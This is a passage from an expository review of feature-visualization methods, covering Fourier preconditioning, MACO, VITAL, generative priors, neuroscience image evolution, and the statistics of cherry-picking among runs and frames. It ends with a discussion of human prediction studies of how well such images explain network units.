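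Optimization specialists call such a change of scale preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* describes it as stretching and shrinking the region from which the optimizer climbs to each peak. The article leaves open whether the Fourier recipe leads to different peaks or only reaches the same ones faster. With ordinary optimization, the images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is just very slow. But the Fourier recipe reduces high frequencies even with every other regularizer switched off.

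Both could be true, because slow convergence can itself act as a regularizer. Suppose there is only one peak, and each step closes 5 percent of the remaining distance for the low-frequency wave and 0.05 percent for the high-frequency one. After 100 steps, the low-frequency wave has covered 99 percent of the distance and the high-frequency wave 5 percent. After 2,560 steps, the high-frequency wave has covered 72 percent. The picture of the same unit is therefore smooth if optimization stops early and detailed or noisy if it continues.

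The scales in the recipe come from photographs, where slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. The recipe scales the frequencies so that they all have equal energy. Colours need a separate correction, because a spot that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue as well. The recipe measures this correlation in the training images, writes it as a matrix $C$, and factors it into $C = LL^\top$ (a Cholesky decomposition). With $L$ as the colour part of $A$, every step multiplies the gradient by $C$. If the three colours have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient in red alone raises red by 1 unit and green and blue by 0.9 each, so the pixel gets brighter and only slightly redder.

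So the natural look of these images comes partly from photographs, even though no photograph appears in the run. The paper that introduced the recipe describes the images as looking "a lot better" and taking shape sooner, but acknowledges that the other settings make a fair comparison hard.

### MACO, which fixes the frequencies

The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made ten Fourier visualizations for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Preconditioning only slows the growth of high frequencies, and in very deep networks they seem to build up eventually.

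Their method, MACO, rules this out. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which says where its crests lie:

$$z = r\,e^{i\varphi}$$

MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize and makes the penalty strength $\lambda$ unnecessary. MACO still adds random noise and takes random crops that keep about a quarter of the image, and a run takes 256 steps. An optional mask then fades out the areas where the gradients stayed small during the run.

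Unlike preconditioning, MACO changes which images are possible. Its picture of a unit that responds to fine mesh can't have more fine detail than the average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization, such as one that exposes a misleading cue the network relies on, may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

They tested MACO on two vision transformers and a version of ResNet50, a convolutional network, with 500 class visualizations. In the networks' intermediate layers, MACO's images were closer to real images of the class than the 2017 recipe's were. Six other classifiers also recognized MACO's images more often, in all 18 pairings with the three source networks. VGG assigned 90 percent of the MACO images made for ResNet50 to the intended class, compared with 20 percent of the older recipe's. The gap was much smaller on the Fréchet inception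 distance (FID), another common measure of realism, where lower scores mean closer to photographs. For ResNet50, MACO scored 313 and the older recipe 318.

They also ran a study with 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and judged which copy would activate an output unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen images from the 2017 recipe, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen no visualizations.

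Removing MACO's components one by one shows a trade-off between how strongly an image activates the class and how natural it looks. For one of the transformers, the complete method reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the mask, the crops and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were less like real ones. Captions often say that such an image shows what the unit "responds to most", which isn't true of the more natural version that readers see.

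### VITAL, which imitates real activations

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, do not use maximization. They collect real images associated with the target and make a new image whose activations have a similar distribution to theirs.

1. Choose the reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
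2. For each channel in several layers, sort the activations of each reference image from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
3. Sort the new image's activations in the same way and compare them with the average, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences.

For a channel with four positions, reference activations of (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 7) average to (0, 1, 2, 6). If the new image has activations of 3, 0, 9 and 4, their targets are 1, 0, 6 and 2, and the mean squared difference is 4.25. The positions don't matter, so the image can't copy a reference pixel by pixel. Filling it with repeated dog faces no longer helps, because too many positions would have high activations. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, so that grass, for example, doesn't appear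 in the visualization of a beak detector.

The results look impressive. The table uses CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, as an independent check. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of a network's activations. The last three rows come from a test in *VITAL*'s supplement that added images of other classes to the 50 references.

| Images for the classes of ResNet50 | Correct class according to ResNet50 | Correct class according to CLIP | FID |
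|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69% | – |
| Fourier coefficients | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | 36 |
| VITAL | 100% | 67% | 59 |
| VITAL, 5 stray images added | 100% | 61% | 73 |
| VITAL, 10 stray images added | 100% | 56% | 87 |
| VITAL, 20 stray images added | 100% | 47% | 113 |

In the last rows, however, CLIP's recognition rate fell by 19 percentage points because the researchers had changed the reference images, while the network, the target and ResNet50's result stayed the same. When they drew the references at random, regardless of class, the visualizations lost coherence. An image made to match the activations of 50 cat photographs should look like a cat to CLIP and to people, so the resemblance tells us little about how the network recognizes cats.

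In one of their examples, when they weighted activations by relevance for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained, apparently because the network relies on the cap. The unweighted version shows a whole mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between what is easy for people to interpret and what is faithful to the network's reasoning. For classes, they leave activations unweighted by default.

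The comparison with MACO also depends on who ran it. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of MACO's images for their ResNet50. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on a ResNet50, the network itself recognized only 29 percent, and 2 percent at a higher resolution. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that a method's score depends heavily on its settings. The Fourier images in the table also differ from the 2017 recipe because they use MACO's crops and noise.

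Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to judge the images. VITAL did best when people rated how well an image matched a class name or real images that activate a unit, and when they described it in their own words. The rating against real images favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from the activations of such images. The free descriptions are a fairer test of readability, though not of faithfulness. In a second study, 42 people answered correctly for units inside the network 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with Fourier images. That study covered only nine such units, and the researchers give no score for people who saw no visualizations.

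### Generators as priors

A learned prior goes further. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, it learns to do so by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from photographs. The optimizer adjusts only the code, and the generator $G$ supplies the rest:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\, a(G(z))$$

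The formula for the step still holds if $A$ is replaced by $J$, the table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes slightly, so the image moves by roughly $\epsilon JJ^\top g$. But a code of 4,096 numbers can move an image of 150,528 numbers in at most 4,096 independent directions. The step can therefore be zero even when $g$ is not. The search then stops at an image that small pixel changes could make activate the unit more strongly, because the generator can't produce those changes.

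*Feature Visualization* says that learned priors produce the most photorealistic images, but that readers may then be unable to tell which parts of a picture reflect the network under study and which reflect the prior. If a generator makes only sharp pictures of single objects, it will make one for every unit, even a unit that responds to a patch of brown.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, often guided by a text prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe two such methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which adjust the prompt's numerical representation until the resulting images activate the target, so the search is limited to images that some prompt can produce. They argue that such methods can work for classes, which have names, but fail for features inside the network that are hard to put into words.

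In a blinded test with 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. DiffExplainer averaged 1.95 and MACO 1.92. The researchers' own method, which uses a diffusion model without prompts to sample from a tilted image distribution, averaged 2.92. They warn that even this method may favour plausible-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

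In another demonstration, they generated four images for a single DINOv3 feature, using a prior that rewarded similarity to a fixed text prompt, as measured by CLIP. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the similarity score rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the images changed completely. Anyone who wanted the feature to seem to encode the prompt could have published only the last image and truthfully reported a high activation. The demonstration covers only one feature. All four images do activate it, so the fault would lie in leaving out the other three.

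### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face this problem too, because they use generators to find out what neurons respond to. For *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of macaques. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so they used a genetic algorithm. They showed a monkey 40 images and measured the neuron's firing. Then they kept the codes of the ten images that made it fire most, made 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 generations. The neurons' response to the generated images changed significantly over the generations in 45 of 46 experiments, and it nearly always rose. Some images came to resemble a monkey's face or a person in a mask and gown.

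The generator had learned from more than a million photographs, so its images reflect those photographs as well as the neuron's preferences. It is still fairly flexible. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator learned to rebuild photographs from the activations they cause in an image classifier, and that codes absent from its training data can produce shapes that resemble no particular object.

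In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) used a more restrictive generator, BigGAN, which makes photorealistic images of objects and whose input includes a code for 1,000 object categories. They built models that predict the activity of three human brain regions, thought to respond to faces, places and bodies, and optimized images for each. The images clearly showed faces, places and bodies. This result alone would be hard to interpret, because BigGAN would have produced something recognizable anyway.

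But they also had evidence that didn't involve the generator. They ran about 3.5 million photographs through the models and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted response for each region. Every one belonged to the expected category. Even after they removed the dataset of faces from the pool, the top images for the face region all contained faces. To check that the test could fail, they repeated it with units in AlexNet that had seemed to prefer faces in a smaller test, and 85 percent of the top photographs for those units were not faces. Their claim about the brain regions therefore doesn't depend on the generated images, although it still relies on the models' predictions.

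Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested the effect of the prior. They optimized images for the same macaque neurons with two generators in parallel, BigGAN and the more flexible one from the 2019 study, whose images look more like textures. For one recording site, BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the other generator produced a brown curved surface. The two sets of images activated the neurons about equally strongly. The site more likely responds to a curved edge, which the bird's neck contains, than to birds, but someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that it was a bird neuron.

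Across 154 such pairs, the two images from one site had an average similarity of 0.414, as measured by a neural network, compared with 0.397 for images from different sites. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread of about 0.08 in each group. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a pair from one site would be more similar than a pair from different sites only about 56 percent of the time. But this measure compares whole images and may miss shared details. When Wang and Ponce mapped which areas of each image best predicted the response, the maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 within a site and almost zero between sites.

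A prior can also make the search fail. In the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges, all ten runs with the texture-like generator raised the firing rate significantly, but none of the ten runs with BigGAN did.

### What differences between targets can still show

A prior that is the same for all targets can't explain differences between their pictures, even though the evidence so far seems to support the view that the prior decides what a picture shows. When the same generator with the same settings repeatedly produces dark spots for one unit and straight lines for another, the difference must come from the units.

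The work on monkeys offers some support for this. When Ponce and colleagues repeated their experiment on different days, the images varied but kept consistent features for each recording site. For one neuron, the images showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots all three times. When they later tested the neuron with 2,550 ordinary pictures, five of the ten that produced the strongest responses were of a monkey's head and torso. Similarity to the generated images also helped to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to a new picture. Wang and Ponce found that, in both artificial networks and the brain, images from one unit were more alike across the two generators than images from different units.

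However, the reply supports only comparisons. If a generator turns everything into animals, a cat for one unit and a bird for another suggest that the units differ, but not that either encodes animals. The comparison also needs several runs per unit, because results vary between runs. The prior has to stay the same, so a researcher who adjusts the regularizer for each unit until the picture looks right can't use this defence. VITAL has a similar weakness, because its reference images change with the target. Two VITAL images may differ because the units differ or because the references do, and only a run with swapped references could separate the two causes.

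A small example from 2021 suggests that the picture doesn't depend entirely on the settings. A newcomer to the field wrote a bare-bones feature visualization program for a course project, adapting most of it from public DeepDream code instead of using the standard software library. The program's picture of one unit wasn't identical to the one in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of feature visualizations, but the newcomer thought both clearly showed the same feature. This was a single unit, judged by eye by the person who had made the image, so it doesn't show how often different programs produce the same feature. Still, if the settings alone had determined the picture, a different program would have had little reason to produce the same feature.

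## Choosing the run, the step and the frame

Even with one target and one parameterization, a researcher has many images to choose from. Each new seed starts another run, each run passes through thousands of intermediate images, and if the output is a video, it has dozens of frames. Five seeds, ten saved steps per run and 48 frames per video give 2,400 stills of a single target. Neighbouring steps and frames look much alike, so these are not 2,400 independent attempts. But someone who picks among them by eye still has far more chances of finding a particular picture than someone who makes one image.

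### Different runs of the same target

Activation is a poor guide to which run to show, because different runs often end at nearly the same level. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes searches that adjust a generator's input without using gradients, each trying 10,000 images. With different random starting images, the final activation had a standard deviation of less than 10 percent of its value, but the finished images differed in their pixels. Some difference is expected because a unit may respond equally well to a shape in several places. If five runs end within a few percent of each other, showing the one with the highest activation is a clear rule, but a trivial change could make it select another image.

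The starting image can also determine which facet of a unit appears. In their work on multifaceted units, Nguyen and colleagues started runs from single photographs. Some results showed the same facet as the photograph, but the optimizer had completely redrawn the main subject, and two runs for ostriches produced more than one bird.

Fixing the seed often doesn't make a run repeatable. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on interpretability, describes six runs for each of eight classes. All six started from the same noise image with the same settings, yet they produced six similar but different pictures. The thesis presents this as an advantage because several pictures show more of what a neuron has learned, which is true if readers see all six.

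Rounding is one likely cause. Graphics processors can add up long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, and with 16-bit numbers the order affects the result. Above 2,048, this format can only represent even numbers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Over thousands of steps, small differences like this can make two runs produce different images.

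Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers of explanations declare their seeds beforehand or combine the results of several seeds. Seeds are a weaker safeguard if repeating one gives a new image, because a researcher can declare five seeds, run each ten times and choose from 50 images. A declaration would also need to cover the number of runs.

### Different steps of the same run

Neither a preset number of steps nor an activation threshold establishes that the picture is finished. With the Fourier recipe, broad shapes appear earlier than fine detail, so an early image and a late one can suggest different captions for the same unit.

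The same thing happens with videos. In *Leaping Into Memories*, Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023) optimized short videos for networks that recognize human actions. For the class "riding on a bike", the outlines and movements of people and objects appeared first, and later steps added visual detail. They take this order as a sign that the network has learned a hierarchy of features. But the order could also come from the optimizer, because one that favors broad shapes can produce it whatever the network has learned.

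The picture may keep changing after the activation plateaus. In the experiments in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, the loss levelled off within 2,000 steps for images of 224 by 224 pixels, but runs of 10,000 steps on images of 768 by 768 pixels gave different kinds of pictures. The "lemon" image contained whole lemons and slices, some in close-up and some far away, on a grey background. The thesis attributes the mixture of views to the larger image and the richer colour and detail to the extra steps, but image size and step count changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

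How much such settings matter depends on the network. For 26 classes of everyday objects and animals, the thesis reports that the images stayed broadly stable under different regularizer strengths. For a network that classified chest X-rays as male or female, the images varied greatly with the step size and other settings, and people could hardly interpret any of them. A researcher working on X-rays therefore has a wider range of images to choose from and is less able to tell which is right.

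### Frames of a synthesized video

For a video, researchers must also choose which frames to show, because a printed figure has room for only a few. The optimizer raises a score for the whole clip, so that score is no basis for choosing one frame over another.

Stergiou and Deligiannis start from eight frames of random noise, about 1.2 million numbers, and update them 2,000 times. The optimizer raises the probability of an action class and pulls the network's average activations towards those for a real video of that action. These two objectives don't ensure that the frames form a continuous movement, so a regularizer penalizes differences between the network's activations for neighbouring frames. It also penalizes frames further apart for being too similar.

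The regularizer gives the researcher considerable control over how much the frames differ. When Stergiou and Deligiannis applied it to all of the network's layers, they got videos in which almost nothing moved, while applying it only to the last layer gave visible motion. The number of distinct pictures in a clip therefore depends on this setting as well as on the network. The researcher also sets the number of frames. Using 16 frames instead of 8 doubled the number of stills but made almost no difference to recognition. One network assigned 87.0 percent of the videos to the intended class with 16 frames, compared with 86.7 percent with 8.

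Some of their figures leave out the last two frames of each video for lack of space, as a footnote explains. The rule is the same for every video, so they could not use it to favour a particular result.

Newer methods use video generators. In *TRANSPORTER*, Stergiou (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos in words. The method learns to alter a generated video to reflect a change in the model's score for a word, for example from "wipe" to "spray". It can also apply the change to only some frames. In one clip, a person wipes a car door in some frames and sprays it in others, and a spray bottle blends into the transition. A single still would show one action or the other, depending on the frame chosen.

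The older methods did badly in Stergiou's comparison. For the word "walk", one based on activation maximization produced only an abstract shape. The new videos show full scenes, but much of their realism comes from the generator, which raises the same doubts as learned priors do for still images.

The largest search of this kind is in *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026), which made two-second videos for regions of the human visual cortex, using a model that predicts brain activity from video. The search adjusts a text prompt, and generators produce the pixels.

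1. Describe an image by choosing an option in each of 30 categories, such as lighting, texture or body action. There are 614 options in total.
2. Generate an image from each of 20 such prompts, turn it into a motionless clip, and let the brain model predict how strongly the target region would respond.
3. Keep the best 30 percent, mix and mutate their options to make new prompts, and continue until the search has tested 400 images.
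4. Use the best image as the first frame of a video, and search in the same way over 200 descriptions of movement.

Running the procedure with 32 seeds per region took 19,200 evaluations. Each of the 32 final videos lasts two seconds at 24 frames per second, so one region has 1,536 final frames. The brain model averages its features over time and predicts one response for the whole video, so individual frames have no scores.

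Tang and colleagues tested the first frame of each final video as a motionless clip. In the model's arbitrary units, the video's predicted activation was higher than the still's by 0.61 in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, and by 0.14 in the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds to faces. By this measure, a still from an MT video leaves out much more of what drives the response than a still from an FFA video. They didn't test the other frames in this way.

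For the main comparison, they kept only the prompt categories that suited each region's known preferences. The search for the face area therefore had little chance of finding anything unexpected, so the faces in the resulting videos are weaker evidence than they may seem.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues guards better against this. They started from a picture of abstract objects, such as two stacked plasticine discs, searched only over movement, and used prompts to forbid extra objects and human-like shapes. For a region involved in perceiving social interaction, the clips with the largest gains still developed face-like features and coordinated movements. They ran 384 seeds per starting picture and displayed the three clips with the highest predicted gain and the three with the lowest. Readers can see the selection rule and some of the failures, but not what a typical clip looks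 like, because the clips in between aren't shown.

### Seven brain regions with five runs each

In May 2026, Bladon and Bent published a smaller study that shows the problem of choosing among runs more clearly, because they printed a whole grid of results and then replaced one.

They studied TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from video, sound and text. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on scans from 695 others (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. For each clip, TRIBE v2 predicts the activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Its visual input is the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, rather than the video itself.

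Bladon and Bent wanted to know whether this model had learned what different brain regions respond to. They avoided generators because a face-shaped image might reflect the generator rather than the region. They optimized still greyscale images, using Fourier coefficients on a coarse grid of 64 by 64, and repeated each image 64 times to make a motionless clip. Every run took 3,000 steps. The optimizer lowered the loss

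$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\hat{y}_v \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|\bar R|}\sum_{v \in \bar R}\hat{y}_v \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert S\rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of points in the target region, $\bar R$ is the rest of the brain surface, $\hat{y}_v$ is the predicted activity at point $v$, and $S$ is the list of Fourier coefficients. With $\beta = 1$, the first two terms reward activity in the target region and subtract the average activity everywhere else. Bladon and Bent added the subtraction because maximizing only the target region's activity tended to activate many regions at once. The last term discourages strong waves in the image. They set $\lambda$ to 0.001, the smallest value that visibly suppressed unwanted texture.

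They ran five seeds for each of seven regions and used the run with the highest final activation in their results table. An activation of zero is roughly the average level in the scans.

| Target region | What the images look like, according to Bladon and Bent | Activation of the target | Gain over random noise | Most active other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Dense fields of small edges | 0.155 | 0.179 | V2, 0.123 |
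| V2 | Similar to V1, with slightly more junctions | 0.138 | 0.143 | V1, 0.158 |
| V3 | Larger patterns | 0.179 | 0.183 | V4, 0.251 |
| V4 | Curves two to three times the scale of V1 | 0.292 | 0.248 | FFA, 0.144 |
| MT (motion) | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 | 0.700 | FFA, 0.152 |
| FFA (faces) | Eyes, noses, mouths and jaws | 0.339 | 0.359 | MT, 0.189 |
| PPA (places) | Straight parallel lines | 0.266 | 0.237 | V4, 0.132 |

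V1 to V4 are successive stages of early vision, and PPA is the parahippocampal place area. The increase in scale from V1 to V4 matches what neuroscientists have found in the brain. The streaks for MT look like motion blur, even though nothing in the clip moves. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 has learned signs of motion that also occur in still pictures. MT's high activation is less striking than it looks, since a high average is easier to reach over only 38 points and noise drives MT's activation well below zero.

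In their table, two of the seven images activate a neighbouring region more than their target. The caption wrongly gives V3 as the only case, since the V2 image activates V1 at 0.158 and V2 itself at 0.138. They mention the 0.158 in their discussion, but compare it with the V1 image's effect on V1.

The loss barely penalizes activating a neighbour of V2 that responds to the same patterns. V1 has 523 of the roughly 20,000 points outside V2, or about 2.6 percent, so raising the activity of all of V1 by 0.1 adds only about 0.0026 to the penalty, while raising V2 by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward. Image classifiers behave similarly. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that maximizing the "hartebeest" class is likely to give an image that also strongly activates "impala", another antelope.

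### What changed when they varied the recipe

Bladon and Bent also varied how they generated images for the face area. In one test, optimizing at low resolution first and then at higher resolutions raised their measure of selectivity from 3.59 to 13.33. They explain that the optimizer had to settle the broad structure before it could use fine texture to raise the activation.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. They define selectivity as the target's activation divided by the average activation of the other regions. In the table's FFA row, the other six values are a mix of positive and negative and average only 0.006, so the ratio is about 55. If the value for PPA were just 0.03 lower, the ratio would be about 290, although the image would hardly be more selective in any useful sense. A ratio this sensitive to small changes can't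 show that one recipe is almost four times as good as another. Starting at low resolution was not clearly better in the greyscale setting, and they didn't use it for the main grid.

They also compared greyscale with colour. The colour image reached an activation of 0.343 and the greyscale image 0.339, a difference of about 1 percent. Colour gives the optimizer three times as many numbers to adjust, and the result was a pink and teal tint and fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent preferred greyscale for the grid because they consider its activation a more faithful measure of the response to a face. But when they placed an optimized image next to a photograph, they showed the colour version, and they say openly that they did so because it is easier to recognize as a face.

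In an earlier experiment, they penalized activity only in V4 and MT, the two regions that most often responded together with the face area. This lowered MT's activation from 0.19 to 0.05 and V4's from 0.12 to 0.11, but the face area's activation also fell, from 0.339 to 0.289. They write that both versions are defensible, depending on what one wants to emphasize. They don't report how much the results vary between seeds for any of these comparisons, so the difference between colour and greyscale may be due to chance.

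The photograph was a frontal portrait, converted to greyscale and repeated 64 times like the optimized images. Its predicted activation in the face area was 0.080, about a quarter of the optimized image's. A line drawing of a face reached 0.039, and random noise averaged −0.020. The comparison stays within one model, as *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) recommends for TRIBE v2's numbers. But it includes only one photograph. Another portrait might score 0.03 or 0.30, so we can't infer from this result how strongly the model responds to faces in general. Bladon and Bent say they meant it only as a rough indication of scale.

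Better evidence that TRIBE v2 links faces to this region comes from a test that doesn't depend on any optimized image. d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated standard experiments that show images from several categories for one second each, and compared the predicted responses between categories. The face area stood out for faces and the place area for places, as in real scans.

### The replaced panel

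Bladon and Bent's main figure has 35 panels, one for each combination of region and seed. In one of the five face panels, they replaced the image from the original run with "the clearest face the pipeline has produced", according to the caption. They add in the discussion that this image did not have the highest activation in its column. The 0.339 in the table therefore belongs to another image.

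They don't say which run or seed the replacement came from, how many images they had made by then, or what the original panel looked like. According to the caption, all 35 images were made with identical settings, but that may or may not cover the replacement. Right after describing the replacement, they mention that rounding differences make runs diverge even with identical seeds. This would fit a repeat of the same run, but they don't say so. They had also tried several other versions of the recipe, and "the pipeline" could include any of them.

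Several things count in their favour. They disclose the replacement twice and show the other 34 panels, including images that are hard to read. They report facial features in all five face runs, so by their account the replacement made the column clearer without changing what it shows. They used the same settings for all seven regions, so the settings alone can't explain why one column has faces and another has lines. They also declined to describe the lines for the place area as buildings or landscapes, although this would have suited their argument.

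On the other hand, they judged the images themselves, knowing which column was supposed to contain faces. An ambiguous dark spot looks more like an eye to someone who expects a face. They had no independent raters, and they mention showing the images to human observers only as future work. Shuffling the 35 images and asking people to sort them by region would take little effort. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar blinded test, in which both people and two AI models rated the images.

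Their advice to other researchers is the most questionable part. They recommend inspecting several runs to choose representative images, because activation is a weak guide to how readable an image is. Inspection could help find a typical image if the person doing it doesn't know the target. But someone who inspects five runs of the face area and picks the best face will get a face if any run produced one. The expected answer has then guided the choice, so the published image is no longer evidence for that answer.

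The replacement probably doesn't change the study's broad result, but the faces may well be less clear than they look in the figure. A reader can't tell by how much without seeing the original panel.

### How quickly accidental matches add up

The earlier example of 120 settings assumed a 2 percent chance that an image passes by accident for a picture of a given concept, such as a face. With the same invented figure, the chance of at least one match among $N$ independent images is

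$$1 - 0.98^N.$$

The chance is about 10 percent for 5 images, 33 percent for 20, more than 50 percent for 35 and 95 percent for 150.

$N$ is the number of images from which someone chose by appearance, which may be far smaller than the number they made. If someone makes 150 images and publishes the one with the highest activation, the chance that it is an accidental match is still only 2 percent, provided that resemblance is unrelated to activation. For "the clearest face the pipeline has produced", $N$ is the number of images the pipeline had produced, which nobody outside the project knows.

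The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Suppose the 150 images come from five videos of 30 frames each. If every frame of a video looked the same, there would be only five distinct images, and the chance of a match would be 10 percent rather than 95.

Real videos fall in between. Suppose that 2 percent of frames still pass for a face, but that after a matching frame the next one matches with a probability of 0.9. For the overall rate to stay at 2 percent, a frame that follows a non-matching one can match with a probability of only about 0.002. The chance that a video contains no match at all is then

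$$0.98 \times 0.998^{29} \approx 0.92,$$

and for all five videos it is about 0.67. So the chance of at least one match is about 33 percent, the same as for 20 independent images. The 150 frames are worth about 20 separate tries.

Correlation between frames also lets a cherry-picker present one chance match as several. In this example a match lasts ten frames on average, unless the video ends first, so someone who finds one can print five neighbouring frames that all look like a face. A reader may take them for five confirmations.

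The steps of a run overlap in the same way, because each image differs from the previous one by a small update. Separate runs are usually less alike, but they aren't fully independent, since they share the target, the network and the recipe. If the pattern that most activates a unit resembles an eye, every seed may produce an eye-like image.

In the face column, four runs remain after the replaced panel is left out. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of resembling a face, the chance that all four did would be about one in six million. So if Bladon and Bent's descriptions are right, luck with the seeds is an unlikely explanation. But the four runs could also agree because the region's prediction depends on a pattern that only happens to look like part of a face. The independent evidence about the face area makes this less likely here, but there may be no such evidence for an unfamiliar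 unit in an image classifier.

The calculation so far applies to a researcher looking for one particular concept. A researcher who will accept any recognizable picture is much more likely to succeed. The table assumes 20 acceptable concepts, each with an independent 2 percent chance of appearing in an image.

| Independent images inspected | Chance of matching one given concept | Chance of matching any of 20 concepts |
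|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 95% | almost 100% |

A published picture of something recognizable is therefore weak evidence if the researcher settled on the concept after seeing the images. Bladon and Bent had an advantage over most researchers who study artificial networks. Neuroscientists had already described what each region responds to, so they knew beforehand that the face area should give faces. It is less clear what they should have expected from a motion region, since the images can't move. They had thought it might produce nothing interpretable, and they identified the streaks as motion after seeing them.

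Nobody seems to know how large the 2 percent should be. No one appears to have combined many targets, parameterizations and frames and counted how many of the results people find readable. Some studies cover parts of this. Görgün and colleagues found that their method gave about ten times as many highly rated images as the others they tested, but they compared methods rather than frames. Zhou and colleagues also compared finished images from a few methods in their blinded test. Tang and colleagues had hundreds of seeds and thousands of frames, but ranked the videos by predicted activation and did not ask people what they saw.

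A study of moderate size could measure the chance of an accidental match in a real network. Fifty units, three parameterizations, five seeds and four frames would give 3,000 images. Raters who don't know the targets could name what they see in each image, and the researchers could count how often a given concept is named for units unrelated to it. Until someone does this, the calculation can show only how the chance of an accidental match grows with the number of images.

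## What people can predict from the images

People may learn nothing about a unit from a readable picture of what it responds to. Several groups have therefore asked people to look at feature visualizations and then predict how a unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The subtraction matters because people can often guess fairly well without any explanation.

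### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. A participant sees 18 reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. The participant then tries to pick which of two photographs, shown between the two sets, activates the channel more, with a 50 percent chance of being right by guessing.

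To make the task as easy as they could, the researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by activation, then took the right answer from places 91 to 110 and the wrong answer from the bottom 20. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 method and its diversity term, or photographs from the two ends of the ranking. Some blocks had no reference images.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, both well above chance. By the survey's definition, the synthetic images were therefore worth about 30 points and the photographs about 40. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

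The second experiment had 23 participants, and the 13 laypeople among them did about as well as the experts. With the same 18 reference images, accuracy was 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, which is the condition closest to reading a paper that shows one picture per unit, accuracy was 65 percent for a synthetic image and 73 percent for a photograph.

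Photographs have an obvious advantage here because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They also note that the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Stopping the optimization when the synthetic images reached the photographs' activation level removed this difference, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

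### Hand-picked and random channels

The first experiment also includes the most direct test of whether published examples mislead by being unusually good. Of its 45 channels, 36 were chosen at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of GoogLeNet's nine modules. The researchers picked the other nine because their visualizations looked interpretable. Seven of these came from examples that Olah and colleagues had singled out in 2017, and the researchers added two for layers those examples didn't cover.

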